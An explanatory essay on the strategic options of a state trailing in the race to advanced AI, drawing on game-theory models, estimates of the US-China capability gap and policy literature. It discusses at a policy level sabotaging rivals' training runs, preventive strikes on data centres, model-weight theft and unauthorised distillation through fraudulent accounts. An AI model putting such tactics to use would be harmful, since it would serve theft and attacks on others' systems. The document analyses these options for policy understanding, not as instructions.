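# How a state trailing in advanced AI reasons about its strategic options

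## The race to advanced AI and the choices of a state that is behind

Companies in the United States and China, with growing support from their governments, are trying to build artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses human beings at most kinds of mental work. A state that got there well before its rivals might gain a military and economic lead that they could never close. Suppose the intelligence service of a state that is behind reports that a rival's AI is improving faster than the state's own. If the report is right, the state will be relatively weaker next year, and some measures it could take today will by then be useless or too dangerous. Its government has to choose before the gap grows, without knowing how large the gap will become or what the rival will do with its lead. In most writing on the subject, the United States is ahead and China is behind, but the roles could reverse,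 and many other states are further behind than either.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run an exercise on the opposite situation, in which the leading state fears losing its lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise, in which participants recommend a course of action to the US president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach human-level AI within 12 months. Later they hear that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants government support. Participants who thought that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain a real advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.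 Everyone read the same reports, so the disagreement came mostly from participants' beliefs about the technology.

### Terms

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, counts only systems that can also improve themselves without human help. The stricter definition matters to a trailing state because a rival's lead may become self-reinforcing if its AI can improve itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. There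 is no agreed test for either AGI or superintelligence, and Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, acknowledge that the threshold to AGI may be unknowable.

The leader is the state with the more capable AI, and the other is the trailing state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls them the Frontrunner and the Laggard. "Behind" here means having less capable AI systems. A country can lead in building the most advanced systems and still trail in using AI in its factories and armed forces.

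The trailing state most fears that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar idea, a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn the nuclear balance. They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", a lesser advantage that would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate that such power might come, for example, from an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to respond in kind (The Washington Times, 2025). Whether any AI could give a state this much power over a nuclear-armed rival is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, thinks it could not.

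A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. In June 1967 Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground, when Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai and Israeli leaders expected war. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked.

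A raid on a data centre where a rival is training a new model would ordinarily be preventive, since training a model is not an attack. The distinction between prevention and preemption is less clear if the trailing state thinks the finished model will disable its nuclear deterrent within weeks. Writers also use the two terms loosely. Roussel and colleagues, for example, use "Preemption" for a situation in which both states race and neither attacks the other.

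### Four ideas from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Much of the work on AI races uses it, and knowing four of its terms is enough to follow the arguments.

A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. A state's payoff usually combines its survival, prosperity and standing among other states.

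A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. It can change when the other player's choice changes.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. This makes the combination stable, but it may still be bad for both players.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has one choice that is best whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. The name comes from a story of two suspects questioned separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other.

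Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply these ideas to two evenly matched countries. Each country picks a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and war between great powers. At equal pace each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. Accelerating against a restrained rival then pays if

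(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

which is to say, if the improvement in the odds, multiplied by the difference between winning and losing, exceeds the added danger.

Take some invented numbers: *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1. The left side comes to 1.6, which is more than 1. One country's payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps normal pace | 6 | 3.4 |
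| Country accelerates | 6.6 | 5 |

Accelerating is better in both columns. The rival faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and receive 5 each, although they would have received 6 each if both had held back.

If *c* rises to 3, restraint becomes the best response to a restrained rival, bringing 6 while accelerating brings 4.6. But if the rival accelerates, restraint brings 1.4 and accelerating brings 3, because the rival's acceleration creates the danger either way and holding back only lowers a country's chance of being first. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both countries show restraint and one in which both race, and each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Trust and inspection can help here, as they could not in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that expects its rival to hold back now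 does best to hold back too.

Other moves can lead to the same trap. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China as two players whose economies would grow most if they cooperated, and finds that in a single round they sabotage each other instead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a worse equilibrium, in which both players race even though each expects to lose more than it gains.

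But a leader and a trailing state are not evenly matched. When Roussel and colleagues add a capability gap to their game, a new stable outcome appears in which the leader pauses and the trailing state races. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, and the trailing state races because the pause gives it a small chance to overtake.

### The options

A trailing state has five main options. The first four increase in severity. The fifth, a bargain, differs from the others because it needs the leading state's consent.

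A state that is behind can follow closely. It lets the leader find out what works, then copies the leader's methods, steals the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), trains its own systems on the outputs of the leader's, or puts AI to use faster than the leader does. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of it, in which case an attack on American laboratories would reduce China's own supply of ideas. Following makes sense only if the state can survive coming second, that is, if the leader cannot or will not use its head start to stop others from catching up.

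A trailing state can cut back on safety work by moving staff, computing power and time from testing to improving capability. This makes sense only if the extra speed has a real chance of changing who wins, and if the state considers losing worse than the added risk of an AI escaping human control, a disaster that would harm that state too.

A trailing state can sabotage the leader's projects, for instance by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack, or threaten to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues base their deterrence proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this threat. The trailing state must assume that it can find the project, gain access to it, and delay it enough to justify facing the leader's response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the project's security must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep its AI from spreading to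 non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the project and interfere with it.

A state that is behind can attack openly, with missiles against data centres, chip plants or power stations, or in a wider war. Mueller's definition of preventive attack also covers covert sabotage, so the two differ in degree. The attacker has to believe not only that the leader will otherwise gain an intolerable advantage, but also that a strike would hold it back for long and that its reply would be bearable. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. On their view, a leader that has AGI has more reason to strike than the state behind it.

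The trailing state can also bargain for a halt to advanced AI development. For this to work, the leader must fear something enough to give up its lead, and each side must be able to check whether the other has stopped. Roussel and colleagues argue that a halt can be in both states' self-interest if both consider losing control of superintelligence bad enough.

A government can combine these courses. It can follow closely while it prepares sabotage, and it can use the threat of sabotage to get the leader to negotiate. It can also choose not to respond to the race itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on withstanding the effects of advanced AI, however the technology develops. Their advice is meant for the leader, but a trailing state with secure nuclear weapons could reason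 the same way. Any of the five courses is worth taking only if it is better than this option.

### What the choice turns on

A trailing state's choice depends mostly on how far behind it is, how fast the gap is growing, what the winner would gain, and the drawbacks of each option.

The trailing state's chance of catching up by ordinary effort depends on the size of the gap, which analysts of the US-China contest usually express in months. Whether the state can safely wait depends on how fast the gap grows. A constant one-year gap leaves time for all five options, so it is less alarming than a six-month gap that doubles every year, which will make each option work less well later. Formal models often leave out this growth. Roussel and colleagues treat the gap as a given number, and Abraham and colleagues do not let one country build up a lead, even in the version of their game that runs over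 many rounds.

A trailing state's incentive to gamble depends on how much better winning would be than losing. Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and call the difference between winning and losing the winner's advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser is left with nothing, while at 0.7 it keeps 0.3, perhaps because the new medicines and technologies spread to it too. A trailing government that believes the figure is 0.7 has much less reason to gamble than one that believes it is 1.

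The downsides of an option include expense, retaliation and the risk of disaster. In the same model, racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The 15 percent figure is the paper's own estimate, based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The paper has not been peer reviewed. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good, a 15 percent chance of it is an expected loss of 1.5 times the value of a safe win, so even a state that was sure to win would do better to stay out. But the trailing state cannot escape the risk by pausing alone, because an accident caused by a leader that kept racing would harm everyone.

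### States as single actors

All of this treats a state as one rational person with one set of preferences. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that countries guide what their companies do and that both countries see the same benefits and risks. The simplification makes the calculations possible but leaves out at least three things that could change the answer.

Alibaba's plans are weak evidence of what the Chinese government has decided, because Alibaba is a private firm. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited those plans after a public call in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, which the critics took as a sign that an American pause would hand an advantage to China. Governments may not know much about their own firms either.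 *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises in which governments had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to share. A leading state in that position would find it hard to assure a rival that its laboratories had stopped development. It might also look less frightening to the rival, since Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private American laboratory had built.

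Treating a state as a single rational actor also leaves out domestic politics. In polling that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Abraham and colleagues note that a string of minor accidents might cause a public backlash that slows down the country that had cut corners.

Some leaders do not believe that AGI will arrive soon, or at all. Mueller does not expect it before the 2030s, and he assumes that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years after that to absorb it. A government that shares his view, or doubts that AGI will ever arrive, has no reason to bomb a data centre to stop it, however large an advantage an analyst's model gives the winner. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about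 building the most advanced models. If so, the two countries are pursuing different goals. Mueller argues more broadly that stability depends more on what leaders believe about the technology than on how fast it is really moving. Such beliefs can also make conflict more likely, because a government could attack to stop a weapon that its rival was never going to have.

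## How a trailing state judges what it stands to lose

A government needs to know how far behind it is before it can judge how much to fear coming second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every model at the top of that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four months to 14. The lag is roughly the time Chinese developers take to match an American score. In March 2025, for example, Google released a model that scored 144, and in July Alibaba released one that scored 145.

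Later estimates for China are close to that average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, and quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as putting the American lead at six to nine months. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to the same article, the gap might widen to nine months as Washington tightens its chip controls and American companies make their models harder to copy. The lowest of these estimates, two to three months, comes from an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*.

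Another group of estimates covers open models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This lag is distinct from China's, though readers often confuse the two because most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly. OpenAI has released open models too, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. Tom's Hardware mixes the two lags when it describes a gap growing from "three to six months" to nine. The first figure is Mozilla's estimate for open models and the second is for Chinese ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from comparing different sets of models.

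Gaps in test scores can look much smaller than gaps in months. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October 2026 that the top Chinese models were only 3 percent behind on a test called LiveBench, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Stanford University's yearly AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Yet Tom's Hardware reports that on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese model 47, which is 28 percent lower. Once the best models answer most of a test's questions correctly, a real difference in ability moves the score by only a few points.

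A government also cannot work out from a percentage alone how much time it has. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, were 8.7 points apart, or about seven and a half months at that rate. This estimate is rough because Epoch's margins of error for the two models overlap.

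Developers' own claims are weaker evidence. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it called the model comparable to the best American ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire compared that claim with a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

The best-supported estimate is that China as a whole trails by six or seven months, but that figure is based on models that companies have released. A Chinese planner would care more about the models that American laboratories use internally, because those could help build the next generation.

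### How a small lead could grow

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe how a small American lead could compound into a much larger one, as might happen once AI does part of AI research.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and both states double their AI's capability every four months. (Capability has no unit, so the doubling is only illustrative.) The leader's AI then stays twice as capable. Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to speed up research, and its capability starts doubling every two months while the trailing state's still doubles every four.

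| Months after the speed-up | Leader's capability | Trailing state's capability | Lag at the trailing state's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 months |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 months |
| 8 | 32 | 4 | 12 months |
| 12 | 128 | 8 | 16 months |

After a year the leader is 16 times as capable as the trailing state, which would need 16 months to reach the leader's current level even though it has not slowed down. If the leader moves *k* times as fast as the trailing state, the lag after *t* months is 4 + (*k* − 1)*t* months, so at double speed the lag grows by a month every month.

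The result changes if the trailing state gets the same speed-up once its own AI is good enough. In the example, it reaches that point after four months, when the leader's AI is four times as capable. From then on, both states' capabilities double every two months, and the trailing state is again four months behind. But AI now improves more in each month, so the leader's AI stays four times as capable, compared with twice as capable before the speed-up. A government that tracked only the lag in months would miss this larger gap in capability.

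China might not get the full speed-up, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. But adding computing power and data tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. AI might discover better algorithms that cancel out this effect. Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger, and this matters more to a trailing state than whether today's gap is four months or seven.

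### How a lead would become power

A better model does not by itself give one state power over another. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the ways the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power as AGI develops. For a trailing state, these differ mainly in how much warning each would give.

RAND researchers use "wonder weapon" to mean a weapon, made possible by an AI breakthrough, that could suddenly upset the military balance. Mitre's example of a disabling first cyberattack would fit this description. In the games that Root constructs, the prospect of such weapons gives both countries more reason to compete and makes the contest less stable. Patell and Guest also include defensive inventions. A missile shield that worked would frighten a rival as much as a new missile, because the rival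 could no longer retaliate.

Some writers expect many such inventions at once. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His examples are drone swarms, hacking that cripples an enemy's forces, and new weapons of mass destruction. He also thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 30 percent a year while the other grew by 5 percent, the first would be about eight and a half times as large as the second after ten years.

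Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth of that kind alone, by becoming far richer than everyone else without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. It argues that growth after AGI may be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two countries follow exactly the same path a few months apart, the gap in size between their economies keeps widening, for the same reason as in the doubling example. The essay sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

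Economic change has often altered the balance of power slowly. OpenAI points out that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often mattered more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, invented for commercial shipping, let navies find their longitude at sea, which exposed countries that had been safe from European fleets. A state facing this kind of decline has years to adopt the technology itself, but a state that fears a single decisive weapon may think it has only weeks.

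### The case against a decisive advantage

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers. If AI progress is pictured as a series of levels, advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level the AI gives its owner power over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival only one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it at least as plausible that domination would take a very long lead, such as level 30 against level 15, which would be hard to build. Fearon's view that nuclear weapons would still deter the leader is another reason for doubt.

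A leader would also have to manufacture whatever its AI designed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics, which might speed up production, has progressed slowly. Suppose the leader's AI designs a far better drone, a full force takes 18 months to build, and the trailing state has an equal design seven months later. If both build at the same rate, the trailing state will have about 60 percent of a full force when the leader finishes. China might do better, since it accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, according to the Cipher Brief article.

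Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate, and that the benefit of being first is smaller than it looks. These arguments are strongest for manufactured weapons. They apply much less to cyberattacks, and they would weaken if the leader's AI could run factories without human workers.

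Technology also spreads. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only the highest level would keep out the most capable states. A rival could therefore steal the leader's model and wipe out much of the lead. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong objected that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If China were making progress at 100 times the normal pace, ideas would not reach the United States 100 times faster to compensate. This objection works well against the gradual spread of ideas but less well against the theft of model weights, because the thief gets a finished model all at once, though it still needs enough chips to use it.

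Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count on theft, sabotage and possibly missile strikes to stop a leader from getting too far ahead. This gives a trailing government little comfort, since it would have to carry out those acts itself. They also argue that very fast progress could make the leader lose control of its AI, which would leave no government with a decisive advantage. This would not help the trailing state much either, because it would share in the disaster.

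Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts in a payoff table. In the initial version, a state that races while its rival holds back receives 4, and each state receives 3 if neither races. Because they doubt that racing would bring a decisive advantage, they lower the 4 to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival. But if both race, each gets 1, while a state that holds back against a racing rival gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than restraint and is sometimes better, so a trailing state with any doubt about the leader's restraint should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would answer that the numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, and that a state can influence its rival's choice through its own restraint, deterrence or cooperation. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the case against racing depend on diplomacy as much as on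 doubts about what AI can do.

### Not knowing who has what

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI exists. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she describes a long period in which states know that a powerful technology may be coming but are unsure what their rivals have built, what those rivals intend and what would provoke them. Her argument rests on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in the 1970s. When a state arms to defend itself, other states may not be able to tell that it does not plan to attack. They arm in response, and each side begins to fear that waiting will leave it facing a stronger enemy.

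Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because progress is hidden in datasets, code and private computing clusters. The companies making that progress may also work to different schedules from those their governments plan.

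She concludes that reaching AGI quickly, with enough openness, might be safer than reaching it slowly. By openness she means that governments could follow published test results, training scale and energy use without seeing how the models work. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how a rival will interpret a move such as a blockade, so that fewer crises start from a misreading.

Much of this depends on openness. Kreps admits that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Published test results still allow estimates of China's lag that range from two months to nine. Faster progress without more openness would shorten the uncertain period, but a hidden lead of a few months would matter more during it. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous in itself, since competitors in a hurry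 neglect safety and security. Kreps's case for speed is strongest if the alternative is decades of uncertainty. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027.

### What the leader might do with its lead

A lead is less threatening if the leading state doesn't want to use it against others. Patell and Guest call the worst case "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive AI-enabled advantage to undermine another country's survival. They think such an advantage may well be impossible, but a government that feared it enough might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

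An adversary can doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Patell and Guest give no probabilities, but invented ones make the logic clearer. Suppose a Chinese planner sees a 30 percent chance that the advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States is about to get it if it is possible, and a 20 percent chance that the United States would trample others if it had it. The overall chance of being trampled is then 3 percent. If new evidence convinced him of the first two, the chance would rise to 20 percent, although his opinion of American intentions had not changed.

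Patell and Guest conclude that realistic uncertainty makes it easier for the United States to reassure its rivals, while Kreps considers uncertainty the main danger. They are discussing different kinds of uncertainty. Not knowing whether any AI could overturn the balance of power calms a trailing state, but not knowing what an American laboratory finished last month probably alarms it. A trailing state may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case it needs to feel safe only until then.

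American intentions are especially hard to judge. Patell and Guest note that the officials in charge change, and that the same official may want different things once domination is within reach. No government has ever had that much power, so past American behaviour is a poor guide. Beijing would also find little reassurance in the fact that private companies are building the models. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's, according to a study by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. The Pentagon has since given them more reason to think so by awarding contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

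### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

If Chinese leaders do not expect AGI to decide the balance of power, they have much less to fear from an American lead. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). A panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) made a similar point about "AI Plus", China's programme for spreading AI through its existing industries, and warned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race to AGI.

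But a country's policy can reflect its resources as well as its beliefs. Chan explains in his written testimony that China concentrates on efficient models, adoption and machines in the physical world partly because it lacks computing power and capital. A government that cannot buy enough chips to win at the frontier has good reason to put its effort elsewhere, even if it thinks the frontier matters a great deal.

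Chinese leaders may believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, in which case they would see an American lead as a commercial problem rather than a threat to the state. The evidence for this is thin. Chan, an outside analyst, suggests that officials give little priority to AGI, let alone superintelligence, but this doesn't show whether they consider either one possible. Chinese companies don't fit the claim well either. Chan reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve AGI, and Alibaba's roadmap goes on to superintelligence. Judging by their reaction to AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers may take American AI more seriously as a source of state power than economic planners do. The policy of putting adoption first could also change quickly if an American model did something that alarmed Beijing.

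### The race as an American story

Some critics think the race exists mainly in American minds. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators questioning him after the Cambridge Analytica scandal that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and won large contracts.

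Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a belief spread among Biden administration officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever built it first dominate for good. American policy then concentrated on keeping China from building it first, mainly by restricting its access to chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same shift, from a general worry about the misuse of AI to a fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

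Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment showed that China was in an AGI race. He also co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, so his finding and the article are not independent. Companies profit from the fear of such a race, but that does not make it false. Some of those who spread the idea believe it and have legitimate concerns, according to the article.

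The idea that a lead in AI could bring dominance matters to a trailing state because the leader acts on it. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly proposed that a group of democracies should build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. The group would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became democracies. Those that did not would face a superior AI-enhanced military. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development, but also for keeping the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible". Anthropic writes that America and its allies already hold "tools for AI dominance". A Chinese official who thought the leader was unlikely to use its advantage to dominate China could find reasons in these statements to reconsider.

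It is also unclear how large a lead would satisfy Washington. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people there how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She adds that evaluations have kept showing Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up, often because they mistake its ambitions or resources for working AI. If she is right, Beijing cannot count on the United States to relax at any particular lead.

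Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that talk of a race may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Even if China had been content to spread existing AI through its factories, American policy and insistence that a race was already under way could convince it that the frontier is worth competing for, and so lead it to start racing.

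## Copying, theft and faster adoption as ways to stay close

A government that does not expect to win the race to AGI can let the leader pay for the exploration. Most experiments in AI research fail, and a follower that learns which ones succeeded can skip the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading company tries ten designs at $1 billion each and only one works. With the same budget, a follower that knows which design worked might spend $2 billion to reproduce it a few months later and have $8 billion left for putting AI to use.

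The saving matters most if AI's value comes from wide use. A crude measure of that value is a country's AI capability multiplied by the share of work in which people use it. A leader with capability 100 and a 20 percent share scores 20. A follower with capability 80 and a 30 percent share scores 24, so it gets more value from a worse model. But the follower's share cannot rise above 100 percent, so against a leader at 20 percent it can make up for at most a fivefold gap in capability. In the earlier example of a compounding lead, the gap reached sixteenfold within a year.

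Following closely is a sound choice only if the leader's ideas leak, its lead does not compound, and the follower can get enough chips to train and run what it copies. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some experts expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive.

### When a lead fades and when it grows

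Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines this disagreement with a model of two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Better AI makes wider use easier, use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. The spread of technology to the follower and the time it takes to build up new capital counteract these effects.

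An example with a single gap shows the logic, though it is much simpler than Sytsma's equations. Suppose feedback widens a 10-point gap by 20 percent a year while imitation narrows it by 30 percent. The gap then shrinks by 10 percent a year, to about 6 points after five years. With the two rates swapped, it grows to about 16 points over the same period.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and found that both outcomes are possible under a wide range of assumptions. Use and reinvestment can be enough to make a lead permanent, even if AI never learns to improve itself. The follower does best to act while the gap is small. It can still delay or prevent a permanent lead that comes from use and reinvestment, but an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in a runaway loop, is generally hard to slow or stop once it is under way.

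The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly, that nobody loses control of it, and that each economy makes a single good with one kind of technology. The last assumption leaves out the possibility that one country leads in language models and the other in factory robots, which is roughly what China's policy aims at. The model also covers only economic dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI never lets the winner dominate the losers, the losers may eventually catch up.

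### How ideas and models leak

Published research is the cheapest way to learn from a leader, but it now includes less of the newest American work. Chan told Congress that American companies share fewer of their most advanced findings as research has become more expensive. Chinese laboratories still publish, so much of the benefit of openness now comes to Chinese companies from one another. For example, DeepSeek developed a form of attention (the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another) that needs less computation, and its rival Zhipu adopted it. Some Chinese training methods have become industry standards, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China.

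Papers leave out much of what researchers know, such as which promising ideas failed, so hiring someone from a leading laboratory can save a follower months. China has plenty of people who could use that knowledge. The Cipher Brief says that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers and that DeepSeek released its models openly to attract talent. But American companies have more capital to spend on pay, and what researchers learned at their old laboratory soon goes out of date.

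Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower learn from a model that already exists. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, few enough to pass for a busy customer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but Chan says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusation in a long-running dispute over how to distinguish fraud from standard practice.

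Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so much and does not fully explain China's progress. It also works only on models that outsiders can use. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes one observer who suspects the gap between the two countries is actually widening, because American companies have many unreleased models. If a company kept its best model for its own research, followers could distil only its older ones. They would fall further behind just as AI was speeding up the leader's work.

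Stealing model weights is the only way to copy a model its owner has never released, and it costs a tiny fraction of what training did. It is unclear how much China has gained this way. Chan attributes the small gap to efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power abroad, distillation and "other factors", and does not single out stolen weights.

A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly, whereas the bomb design that Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project stayed useful for years. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every two months, then two months after the theft the stolen copy is half as capable as the leader's current model. With only the weights, the thief does not know how to build the next model, unless the stolen one is good enough to do AI research itself. In that case a single theft could give the follower the same research speed-up as the leader, as far as its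 chips allowed.

### Getting the chips

Chan lists smuggling and computing power abroad among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close, but he gives no figure for either. Smuggling is hard to scale up to match the largest American data centres, which now use hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A company that rents computing power abroad does not have to import chips, but the host government can end the arrangement and would be most likely to do so in a crisis.

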